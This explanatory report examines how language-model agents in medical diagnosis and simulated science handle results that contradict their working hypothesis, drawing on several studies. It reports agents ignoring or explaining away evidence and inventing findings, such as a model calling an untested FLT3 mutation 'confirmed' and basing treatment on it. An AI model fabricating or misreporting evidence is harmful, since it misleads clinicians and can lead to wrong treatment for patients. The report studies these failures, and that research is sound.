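# How language-model agents invent evidence to defend a hypothesis that a test has contradicted

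## Diagnostic agents and what a negative test should change

A diagnostic agent is a language model that works through a patient's case in a loop. It reads the record so far, chooses a test, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it commits to a diagnosis. Researchers build agents this way because emergency doctors also work this way. They suspect something based on the patient's complaint and history, then order tests, which either support the suspicion or don't.

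The agent's working hypothesis is the diagnosis it currently treats as most likely. A contradictory result is a real observation from a test that is less probable if the working hypothesis is true than if it is false. Such a result should make the agent less confident in the hypothesis. One way it can fail to do so is that the agent writes down a finding that supports the hypothesis but appears in no test, note or record. How serious this is depends on how much the contradictory result should have lowered the agent's confidence.

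### One agent, step by step

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, describe LA-CDM, short for Language Agents for Clinical Decision Making. It splits the job between two agents, which are really one small open model (Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which the team trained further for the task) under two sets of instructions. Write $p_j$ for everything the agents have seen about the patient at step $j$. At the start, $p_0$ holds only a summary of the history. Then:

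1. The hypothesis agent reads $p_j$ and outputs a diagnosis $h_j$ and a confidence $c_j$ from 0 to 10.
2. The decision agent reads $p_j$, $h_j$ and $c_j$, writes a short passage of reasoning under the heading "Thought", and either requests one test from a list of twelve or commits to a diagnosis.
3. After a request, the scaffold (the software around the model that formats prompts, runs tools and feeds results back) looks up the result in the patient's real hospital record and appends it to the context. This gives $p_{j+1}$, and the loop starts again.

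In one run that Bani-Harouni and colleagues report, a patient with Crohn's disease has had four days of right-sided abdominal pain. The hypothesis agent proposes appendicitis, and the decision agent asks for a CT scan. The scan shows a fluid-filled appendix about 12 mm across, with signs of inflammation around it. Confidence rises to 10 out of 10, and the decision agent commits to the diagnosis. In another run, the patient has cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, but the model becomes confident in a different diagnosis too early and requests tests that do not exist.

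The obvious place for an invented finding is the decision agent's "Thought", which is free text. The hypothesis agent may output only one word and one number, so it has no room to describe a finding. Going by the published prompts, the hypothesis agent receives test results but not the decision agent's thoughts, so an invented finding would not reach it directly, but it would stay in the conversation that the decision agent continues from. The stored sequence of reasoning, actions and results (the trace) keeps the model's own text separate from the results that the scaffold supplied, so a reader can check one against the other.

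### The patients behind the tests

The records come from MIMIC-CDM, a dataset that Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) built from a Boston hospital's files for *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. It covers 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain: 957 with appendicitis, 648 with cholecystitis, 538 with pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas) and 257 with diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon). The team kept only patients whose first-listed diagnosis was one of these four and dropped anyone whose history revealed the diagnosis. They kept the "findings" from each radiology report and cut the "conclusions", where the radiologist often names the disease.

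Every patient in the dataset has one of the four diseases, and LA-CDM must answer with one of them, so when a test result makes appendicitis less likely, the other three together become more likely. In a real emergency department, the patient could also have some other disease or nothing serious. The records are also retrospective, so a test that no doctor ordered at the time has no result. If the agent requests one, LA-CDM's scaffold returns a message that the test is unavailable and prompts it to choose a different action. That message contains no information about the patient, so an agent that reads it as "normal" has invented a result.

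Accuracy on records of this kind has risen quickly. The best model that Hager and colleagues tested, a descendant of Llama 2, averaged 54.9% when it had to gather the information itself. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., November 2026) extended the design to 10,000 cases and 19 diseases, and the larger models tested reached 82–88%. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu et al., November 2026) tested a text-writing agent, MIRA-v2, on 546 admissions to the same Boston hospital. With Claude Sonnet 5 as its model, the agent got 91.7% right over twelve diseases, and between 91.0% and 99.2% on each of the four in MIMIC-CDM. You can't tell from these scores how an agent responded to a result that contradicted its diagnosis, since it can ignore a scan and still be right.

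### How far a result should move a diagnosis

Two numbers describe how good a yes-or-no test is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. From these one gets the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if the patient has the disease than if not. StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy* gives the formulas for a positive and a negative result:

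$$LR_+ = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} \qquad LR_- = \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the result should change nothing. Above 1 it supports the disease, and below 1 it counts against it.

Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a new probability. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. As Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, set it out, one converts the probability before the test into odds, multiplies, and converts back:

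$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times LR, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{\text{odds}}{1+\text{odds}}$$

In an illustrative case, an agent puts the probability of appendicitis at 70% and orders a scan with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The scan comes back negative. The odds before the scan were 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33, and the likelihood ratio for a negative result is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.123, which is a probability of about 11%.

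Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such people, 700 have appendicitis, and the scan misses 35 of them. The other 300 don't have it, and the scan clears 285 of them. That makes 320 negative scans, of which 35, or 11%, belong to people with appendicitis. So a single negative result should change the diagnosis from likely to unlikely.

The 95% figures are realistic. Cochrane's *How accurate is computed tomography for the diagnosis of acute appendicitis* pooled 64 studies with 10,280 participants and found a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.94. It also warns that none of the studies was of high quality and that they may overstate CT's accuracy.

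Bao and colleagues' agent shows how test results change its estimates, because it logs a probability for every diagnosis after every test and, unlike MIRA-v2, writes no reasoning. For one patient with multiple sclerosis and a severe headache, the agent initially gave bleeding around the brain a probability of 0.79. After a normal head CT, "none of the listed diseases" became the most probable option. An MRI scan then showed none of the enhancement that inflamed membranes around the brain would produce, and the probability of meningitis fell from 0.43 to 0.12, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.18. The chemistry of the spinal fluid then raised it to 0.76, an implied ratio of about 23. The patient did have meningitis, so the agent had lowered its estimate in response to a misleading MRI result and corrected it after a further test.

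A model that under-reacts to a negative test result is making an error that doctors also make, at least for some tests. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports that practitioners' estimates implied a median likelihood ratio of 1.0 for a negative mammogram, which means no change in the odds of disease. The scientific evidence supports a ratio between 0.05 and 0.24. For a negative chest X-ray in suspected pneumonia, the same practitioners were about right, with an implied ratio of 0.3 against an evidence-based ratio of 0.3.

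### What an agent can do with a contradictory result

Suppose the agent from the illustrative case has its negative scan. The table lists what it might do next.

| Response | What it looks like after the negative scan | Is it sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | The agent drops appendicitis to around 11% and turns to other diagnoses | Yes |
| Repeat or question the test | The agent notes that the report never describes the appendix, and orders an ultrasound | Yes, if the record supports the doubt |
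| Evidence neglect | The agent diagnoses appendicitis as if it had never ordered the scan | No |
| Explaining away | The agent mentions the scan but dismisses it as "probably too early", with nothing in the record about timing | No |
| Evidence fabrication | The agent cites tenderness over the appendix, though it requested no examination and the history mentions none | No |

Psychologists have drawn up longer lists for people. Chinn and Brewer proposed seven ways in which scientists and science students respond to data that don't fit their theory, only one of which is to accept the data and change the theory. Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested the scheme in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* and added an eighth response, professing uncertainty about whether the data are valid. Ignoring the data corresponds to neglect, and several of the others are forms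 of questioning or explaining away, some legitimate and some not. None of the eight is to invent a further observation to support the theory, so that response needs its own row.

An agent can be right to keep its hypothesis after a negative test, because tests give false negatives. How much this matters depends on how probable the hypothesis was before the test. If the probability of appendicitis was 95% before the scan, the odds were 19 to 1, and a negative result with a likelihood ratio of 1/19 makes them even. Appendicitis is then at 50% and may well remain the leading diagnosis, because the other 50% is spread over its rivals. An agent may also have good reason to think a particular test is less accurate than its published figures. Parikh and colleagues point out that sensitivity drops in early disease, and Cochrane puts the sensitivity of CT at 0.91 without contrast and 0.96 with intravenous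 contrast.

Real results can also mislead by raising confidence in a wrong diagnosis. Bao and colleagues' agent was confident and wrong in four of its 546 cases, and the team traced each error to one imaging report that had raised the agent's confidence. But in an average run over the 546 patients, the evidence moved the top-ranked disease from wrong to right about 124 times and from right to wrong four times. An agent should therefore have a specific reason for overruling a result.

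The fault therefore lies in how an agent keeps its hypothesis. One agent might end at 50% because it began at 95% and fully counted the scan, while another might keep the same diagnosis because it ignored the scan. A reviewer can check whether the reason for doubting the result appears in the record, and whether the agent would have raised the same doubt about a positive scan.

Some scaffolds prevent an agent from repeating a test, which is one of the sound responses to a result it distrusts. LA-CDM's instructions forbid asking for any test twice, and MIMIC-CDM stores only the first value of each laboratory test, so a repeat would return nothing new. In this setting, the agent can only order a different test, ideally a discriminating one, whose expected result differs between the two remaining diagnoses.

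### Fabrication, hallucination and lying

From here on, evidence fabrication means stating a finding as observed when it appears in no test result, record or other source the agent was given. An agent fabricates evidence if it writes "The patient has a fever" when no source mentions a temperature, but not if it makes a general claim such as "Appendicitis often causes fever". It also fabricates evidence if it reports a normal troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) after being told that the lab cannot perform the troponin test for this patient, a reply that Schwethelm and colleagues give as an example.

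Hallucination is broader than inventing evidence to defend a hypothesis. It includes any statement by a model that is false or that its sources don't support. The models Hager and colleagues tested hallucinated when they called tools that did not exist, which happened once every two to five patients, but those calls did not add findings to any patient's chart. The difference matters because an invented finding enters the same calculation as a real one. In the illustrative case, an invented finding with a likelihood ratio of 19 would exactly cancel the negative scan and return the probability of appendicitis to 70%.

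The word "fabrication" here does not imply an intent to deceive. Lying is narrower, because a liar believes a statement is false and wants the listener to accept it. Comparing a trace with the patient's record can show that a finding has no source, but not what, if anything, the model represented as true when it wrote the finding. Showing intent would take a different kind of evidence.

### Anchoring and confirmation bias

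Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue against using these two terms interchangeably, as people often do. Both come from human psychology and come up constantly in this area. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first piece of information, which need not be relevant. For example, telling a doctor "you are the 47th patient today" could in principle shift a later numerical estimate. Confirmation bias requires a hypothesis. It means looking for evidence that supports the hypothesis, reading ambiguous evidence in its favour, and discounting evidence against it.

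Anchoring and confirmation bias can both leave a doctor holding on to the first diagnosis after the evidence contradicts it, so the final answer alone doesn't show which bias was responsible. Martínez and Martínez recommend recording what doctors suspect before they meet the cue, and watching which tests they then order. A doctor who requests only tests that could support the favoured diagnosis, and none that could rule out its rivals, is showing confirmation bias. Considering several hypotheses at the outset may be enough to counter anchoring, while countering confirmation bias usually requires a deliberate search for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

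An agent like LA-CDM already supplies much of this data, since it states a hypothesis and a confidence before the first test and after each result. One can also give it the same findings in a different order and see whether the answer changes. Hager and colleagues did roughly that with their Llama 2-era models, and Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by up to 18 percentage points depending on the order. The model could have anchored on whatever came first or could equally have overweighted whatever came last, and a range of accuracies can't separate the two.

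Even a clean demonstration of anchoring or confirmation bias in a language model would establish only a pattern of behaviour. The usual account of anchoring in people is that they start from the anchor and adjust too little, while confirmation bias works through where they direct their attention. A model could produce the same patterns for other reasons, such as regularities in its training text or the position of a finding in its prompt. The two terms therefore describe a model's behaviour without explaining it, and a remedy that works on doctors needs to be tested again on agents.

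## How often agents act on results that contradict their hypothesis

Hospital records are poorly suited to studying how an agent uses evidence, because nobody knows what the tests doctors didn't order would have shown. Outside medicine, researchers can build small artificial worlds and compute the result of every experiment under every possible explanation. They can then check whether an agent saw a result that counted against its answer, and what it did next.

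### A gene network with one hidden fault

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested agents on invented gene networks. Each "organism" has twenty genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals, and three traits. It also has one fault: a gene stuck at high or low activity, or a signal that never switches off. The agent can't see the network, but it can block a gene, turn its activity up or down, or switch on a signal, and then measure the three traits. It has 31 experiments, more than enough to try every gene once. It must then name the fault before it can try a repair. All the names are made up, so no model can recall the answer from its training data.

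Seven models each worked through 60 organisms, for a total of 420 sessions. They were better at repairing the organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis because changing a healthy gene further along the network can compensate for the faulty one.

In 43 of the 60 organisms, at least one other fault would produce the same starting readings as the true fault, and at least one available experiment would tell the two apart. Agents ran such an experiment before giving a diagnosis in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. That is well above chance, since there are about forty possible faults. Still, the useful result was usually easy to interpret and came early enough to follow up. In 97% of these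 sessions, at least one such result came from changing a single gene or signal, and agents typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing one.

Gogleva and colleagues counted an experiment as discriminating if it separated the true fault from any rival that fit the starting readings, whether or not the agent was considering that rival. The 91% figure is therefore the share of sessions that contained useful evidence. The share in which a result contradicted the agent's own working hypothesis could be higher or lower.

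Running more experiments didn't help. Agents reached a correct diagnosis in 26% of sessions with more experiments than the model's median, and in 29% of shorter sessions. The choice of experiment predicted success much better. When agents had pushed the faulty part both up and down, they diagnosed it correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% when they had pushed it only one way. This may simply be because agents test a part more thoroughly once they suspect it.

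Agents also did little to seek results that could prove them wrong. About 24% of the experiments they chose were discriminating, compared with 19% for random choice. Research based on an older puzzle has found similar behavior. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed something too narrow, such as "increasing even numbers", and kept proposing triples that fit the guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the puzzle to measure how often language models propose triples that their current guess rules out. Across 1,200 rule-discovery games in *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models that mostly tested cases fitting their own hypothesis were much less likely to find the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, though, that testing cases that fit can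 be a sensible strategy and isn't necessarily a bias.

### One session, experiment by experiment

In one of Gogleva and colleagues' sessions, an agent considered whether the fault lay in G008, a healthy gene. Experiments 5, 6 and 7 each changed G008 in a different way, and each time one of the traits came out closer to what would be expected from the true fault than from a faulty G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments and then named G008 as the fault, although its repair still worked.

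The agent's apparent stubbornness seems less unreasonable given how close the two explanations' predictions were. In each of the three experiments, the predicted readings differed by no more than 0.10, and the team requires a larger gap before it calls an experiment discriminating. The results favoured the true fault but were not decisive. The decisive result came only at experiment 22, after the agent had locked in its answer, when one trait read 0.60 instead of the 0.79 expected from a faulty G008.

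Weak evidence still adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gives G008 a 50% chance, and three independent results each have a likelihood ratio of 0.6. The odds fall from 1 to $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$, and the probability to about 18%. An agent that judges each result separately and finds none decisive would stay at 50%. To multiply the ratios, an agent has to know what reading each explanation predicts, and in a live session nobody supplies those predictions.

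### Which step of the reasoning fails

To test whether the missing predictions were the problem, Gogleva and colleagues asked the same seven models a series of questions, based mostly on real session logs, that gave less help each time. The last row of the table shows the models' own live sessions on the same 43 organisms, for comparison.

| What the model receives | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
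|---|---|
| One result, two possible faults, and the reading each fault predicts | 97–100% |
| The same, plus a working hypothesis that the result contradicts | 94–100% |
| A full log, two possible faults, and the predictions for every experiment | 88–100% |
| A full log and two possible faults, without predictions | 51–74% |
| A full log only | 37–77% |
| A live session, with the model choosing its own experiments | 9–58% |

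When shown the comparison explicitly, the models nearly always gave up a contradicted hypothesis. If anything, they gave up hypotheses too easily, switching in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases where the two faults predicted almost the same reading and the result should have changed nothing. They could also find the decisive result in a log of about 22 experiments, as long as the predictions were written next to it.

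Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to work out the predictions themselves. Four of the seven models scored between 51% and 58%, which on 43 cases can't be distinguished from the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two faults. Almost all the logs came from Claude Opus 4.6, so the team repeated the comparison with logs from Qwen 3.5. With these logs too, supplying the predictions raised the median model's accuracy by 35 percentage points.

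In the table, Qwen 3.5 scored 53% when it had to choose between two named faults, but 77% when it had to name the fault without any candidates. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing each piece of help makes the task harder. For the question with a working hypothesis, the researchers assigned the hypothesis and asked for a one-word reply, so the near-perfect scores don't show how a model treats a hypothesis that it came up with itself and has pursued for twenty experiments.

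### Ignored results across eight sciences

For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) collected more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying metals dissolved in water. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief because a result refuted it in only 26%.

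These percentages come from a sample of traces, and a language model did the annotating. It was Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the three models under test. The procedure had three steps:

1. The annotator labelled the parts of each message as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment, a commitment and so on, with a supporting quotation.
2. It drew arrows between the labelled parts, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicts.
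3. The team searched the resulting graphs for fixed patterns. Evidence with no arrow leading to any later judgment or hypothesis counts as ignored. A refutation-driven revision requires evidence that leads the agent to replace one hypothesis with another.

Human experts checked 25 traces and agreed with the annotator 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. The experts appear to have graded the labels and arrows that the annotator produced. Their agreement is reassuring about those arrows, but evidence counts as "ignored" when an arrow is missing. The annotator would miss too many arrows because it was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and because it read each trace in windows of 20 messages and so could overlook a result that the agent used much later. The true rate of ignored evidence may well be below 68%.

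The category also covers much more than neglect of a contradictory result, since a trace counts if the agent leaves even one result of any kind unused. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine workflows where there may be no hypothesis to contradict, and was 60% in tasks that require hypotheses. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested a list of 20 candidate molecules, which included the right one, and then guessed at structures without using the list. This was wasteful, but the agent wasn't defending a hypothesis.

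The 26% figure is also hard to interpret because an agent whose first hypothesis passes every test has no reason to revise it. Ríos-García and colleagues describe a more relevant pattern, "contradiction without repair", in which evidence contradicts a hypothesis and the agent neither updates it nor proposes another.

| Model | Traces with a refutation-driven revision | Traces with a contradiction left unrepaired |
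|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 8% |

One trace can contain both patterns, so the columns don't give a success rate. But they do suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after a refutation more often than it let a contradiction stand, which is a less bleak picture than the headline. (The appendix text gives far lower revision rates, 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o. Only the figures in the table above are consistent with the overall 26%.)

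In one of the unrepaired contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly explained away a test result. It was working out the structure of an unknown molecule from its NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms sit in each kind of position. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations are approximate. They are approximate about where a signal falls, which is a weak reason to dismiss a hydrogen count that is off by a factor of two.

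### How much the scaffold contributes

Ríos-García and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate how much the scaffold affects whether a run succeeds. The language model's reasoning ability, measured by a separate set of questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the task and its breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the way agents reason.

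That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The team tried only two scaffolds, both very simple. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text. The other is the standard interface through which models call tools. Neither makes the agent write down what it expects from a test or compare the result with a rival hypothesis. The 1.5% also refers to success at the task rather than the handling of evidence, and every trace behind the 68% and 26% figures came from ReAct. However, when two experts marked 773 traces by hand, the choice of model affected most of the behaviours they marked more than the choice of scaffold did. So swapping one simple scaffold for another changes little, but a more demanding one might still help.

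### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

Unlike a doctor, an agent facing an invented gene network starts with no knowledge of it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents questions whose answers they mostly knew already. Zhang and Li took 18 multiple-choice questions from a biology benchmark, each with a dataset of gene activity in individual cells, and edited the data. In one version they removed the evidence for the correct answer. In another they reversed it, so that the data pointed to a different option.

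One question asks which of four genes marks the cells that line blood vessels in human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker, and all 16 runs chose it with the original data. Zhang and Li then swapped the values of PECAM1 and a muscle-related gene, PAX7, so that PAX7 had the pattern expected of the marker. Eleven of the 16 runs still answered PECAM1.

Across the 18 questions, the Claude agents (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data at all. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Only 41% of runs met Zhang and Li's full standard, which requires a correct answer on the original data, some reaction when the evidence disappears, and a changed answer when it is reversed.

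The runs with missing evidence are less relevant here, since deleting data doesn't produce a contradictory result. The format also pushed agents towards an answer, because it initially had no option to say that the data were insufficient. In one run on the question about blood vessels, Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the data and chose it anyway as "the only option left". When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence.

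Keeping a textbook answer when reversed data contradict it isn't always a mistake either. In one reversed dataset, Sonnet 5 found that RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, was most active in cone cells. It wrote that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods". Zhang and Li count this as a failure to follow the evidence, and they object that agents voice such doubts only about data that contradict the expected answer. But something was wrong with the column, because the researchers had altered it. When a hypothesis starts with a probability well over 99%, one contradictory dataset should lower that probability only slightly, and a data error may be the best explanation.

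That defence covers only some of the runs, because most agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Even so, only 13% of the agents that kept it reported that the data fully supported their answer, compared with 84% of those that followed the reversal.

Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Without any data, the Claude agents' accuracy dropped from 87% to 27%, so the codes had kept them from using most of their prior knowledge. With the original data, accuracy barely changed. When the evidence was reversed, the share of runs that followed it rose from 58% to 93%. The agents had evidently been able to interpret the evidence even when they saw the real gene names, but what they already knew about the genes had been overriding it.

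### Whether belief moves in the right direction

An agent could also go wrong by misjudging which way a result points. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this with real biological findings. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, and the team records its probability for the hypothesis at each step. They express each change as a "weight of evidence", measured in units called decibans:

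$$w = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}$$

This is the likelihood ratio that the model in effect assigned to the result, on a logarithmic scale. The negative CT scan in the earlier example had a ratio of 0.053, or about −12.8 decibans.

On average, every model, including the two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, gave the hypothesis a higher probability after supporting results, a lower one after refuting results, and about the same one after inconclusive results. This is evidence that models can tell support from refutation. However, an average can hide individual mistakes, and one of the benchmark's three fields had no refuting results.

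The changes were too large, however. Igoe and colleagues compared them with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported, using a slope that equals 1 when the changes are the right size and falls below 1 when they are too big. The slope was below 1 for every model, and lowest, at 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without written reasoning, whose changes were about eight times too large. The best was 0.89, for a version of the same model that the team had trained on the task. The team points out that random variation in the models' answers exaggerates the problem somewhat. Still, overreaction is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that clings to its hypothesis, and of how practitioners treated a negative mammogram.

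Igoe and colleagues asked the model about each step in a separate prompt, which included the evidence up to that point but not the probability the model had given before. Their experiment shows how models interpret evidence without an earlier answer in front of them, but a diagnostic agent usually has one.

### Defending a hypothesis or failing to predict

These studies show agents neglecting evidence or explaining it away, but none measures how often agents fabricate evidence to protect a hypothesis. Gogleva and colleagues scored only the final answers, so an invented reading in an agent's notes would not have changed any of their figures. The experts in Ríos-García and colleagues' study had a label for hallucinations, but it covers false statements of every kind. Experiments with medical models and audits of automated research address the question more directly. The percentages in this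 section also may not apply to the current flagship models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and even the newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, predate those flagships.

Agents might neglect results that contradict their hypothesis for two main reasons. An agent may defend its hypothesis by giving too little weight to a result that it can tell counts against it. Or it may be unable to tell, because it can't work out what each hypothesis predicts.

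In the gene networks, failed prediction explains most of the agents' errors, since supplying the predictions brought accuracy close to 100%. Nearly all the replayed logs came from Claude Opus 4.6's own sessions. When it read them as a neutral record with no diagnosis attached, it named the right fault 58% of the time, the same as in the live sessions. If it had been defending its hypotheses in the live sessions, a fresh start should have helped, although the limit on the length of its replies may have held it back. Agents also did no better on organisms where no rival fault fit the starting readings (31% correct) than on those where rivals fit but an experiment could rule them out (30%).

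*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of biochemical optimisation, also counts against the defence explanation. It reports that giving models background information improved their performance only slightly. Either the models relied too much on that information and ignored new data, or they followed new data and disregarded the information. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs from their written reasoning and their choice of experiments. The models seemed to discard most of their initial belief at the first update, which would rule out over-reliance on the background information in that setting.

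Evidence that agents defend their hypotheses has to come from tasks where prediction is easy. Zhang and Li's questions are a good example, since it is easy to predict that a marker gene will be active in the cells it marks. The agents followed the data once the gene names were removed, so their earlier difficulty came from prior knowledge rather than from trouble with prediction.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), agents answered questions by searching a small set of invented documents, each only about a sentence long. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points, but Claude Opus 5 did no worse than without the suggestion. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's loss seems to have arisen during the search, since the share of runs in which it found any document supporting the right answer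 fell by 41 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 found such documents as often as it did without the suggestion, but its accuracy still fell by 15 points. A wrong hypothesis can therefore affect both which documents an agent finds and how it uses them.

"Defends" may still be too strong a word, because the wrong answer in these runs came from the user and the agents may just have been deferring. In a related experiment, Xiao and Yu filled an agent's history with ten steps of work on a dead end. Opus 5 then changed strategy 15 percentage points less often than after a neutral history of the same length. Telling agents that the earlier work was their own, rather than someone else's, made no detectable difference. Ríos-García and colleagues saw something similar when they started agents partway through old runs. When the old run had failed and was nearly complete, agents succeeded at most 12% of the time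 in tasks that required hypotheses. The text already in an agent's context may keep it on a wrong path, whoever produced that text.

Some agents may also skip the comparison. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a planning-style agent that formed hypotheses, tested them, collected evidence, and moved on to the next hypothesis or test without stating how the evidence had changed its belief. Such an agent could overlook a contradictory result even if it could predict the right readings and had no tendency to defend its hypothesis.

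Medical diagnosis is probably more like Zhang and Li's questions than like the gene networks. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of appendicitis, so it should be able to predict that a CT scan of a patient with appendicitis will show a swollen appendix. If it then neglects a negative scan, an inability to predict the result is a less likely explanation than it was for the invented organisms. One could check this by having the agent write down, before each test, the result it expects under each diagnosis. If the predictions are right and the agent still keeps a diagnosis that the result contradicts, the problem must be in how it uses the result.

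## What medical models do when findings contradict a diagnosis

No published study seems to count how often a medical agent receives a negative or normal test result and then invents a finding to support its diagnosis. Counting this would require traces with a working diagnosis, a later result that contradicts it, and then a supporting finding with no source. Researchers have so far labelled these behaviours separately. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long healthcare workflows, has one failure label for agents that bring up contradicting clinical evidence and then ignore it, and others for agents that make up a tool result or a clinical fact. Nobody appears to have checked how often ignoring evidence leads to making it up within a single run.

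### Invented findings in blood-cancer cases

The closest observations come from blood-cancer medicine. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases that a specialist wrote for the study. Each case has three rounds, from a first outpatient visit to the molecular tests used to choose treatment. In each round, the model requests one piece of information at a time and gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

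Seventeen of the models exposed their full reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 read 1,008 of these reasoning traces, labelled the errors, and found at least one in 89 of them (8.8%). Braitsch and colleagues report that "hallucinated information", the label for findings that aren't in the case data, was rare. Invented findings can't have appeared in more than 8.8% of the traces, unless Claude missed some.

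In the clearest of the three excerpts published under this label, Gemini 3.1 Pro was working on a patient whose leukaemia had returned after a transplant. In its reasoning, the model considered requesting the genetic tests, suggested that the option might be a trap, and concluded that it had to answer. It then described the leukaemia as "confirmed" to have a mutation in the gene FLT3, though no result had shown one, and based the treatment on gilteritinib, a drug that targets FLT3. The patient's mutation was in a different gene, TP53, and the test the model skipped would have revealed it.

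This is evidence fabrication, and it could have led to the wrong drug. But it differs from the failure this report covers, because the model invented a finding in place of a test, not after one came back negative. The wording is also somewhat uncertain, because Google releases only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, written by a smaller model. Braitsch and colleagues therefore left Gemini out of the 1,008 traces, so their count doesn't include their best example of fabrication.

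The other two excerpts fit the pattern less closely. Qwen3 Next 80B had already identified a marrow disease caused by earlier cancer treatment. It then cited "significant EBV viremia" (a lot of Epstein-Barr virus in the blood) without clear evidence and made the virus its main explanation. The unsupported finding replaced a correct diagnosis instead of protecting a wrong one. Kimi K2 had no laboratory, imaging or biopsy results from the final round of a case, and wrote that it needed to "synthesize what would likely be found". It listed the usual findings for a plasma-cell tumour and recommended treatment. It presented the findings as typical, which is closer to guessing than to fabrication, though that distinction would disappear if a later step treated them as results.

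Neglect is easier to find in these traces than fabrication. In another case, Qwen3 Next 80B changed a correct diagnosis of acute myeloid leukaemia to one of its subtypes, acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL). It relied on one weakly expressed marker and ignored two others that were strong evidence against APL. In the same trace, the model could have invented test results but didn't. It had asked for two clotting tests, and the system replied that it had already provided the clotting results, though these didn't include the two tests. The model noted that the values were missing and went on without them.

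Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a patient's skin lesion was dark brown, while Kaposi sarcoma is typically violet, but still settled on Kaposi sarcoma without giving a reason to discount the colour. This falls between neglecting a contradictory finding and explaining it away. The patient had a lymphoma. The model did recommend a biopsy, which is a sound response to a finding that doesn't fit.

The annotator's labels need some caution because the researchers reviewed only 50 of its evaluations themselves. In one excerpt labeled as confirmation bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a genetic result and replaces its initial diagnosis with the correct one, as an agent should.

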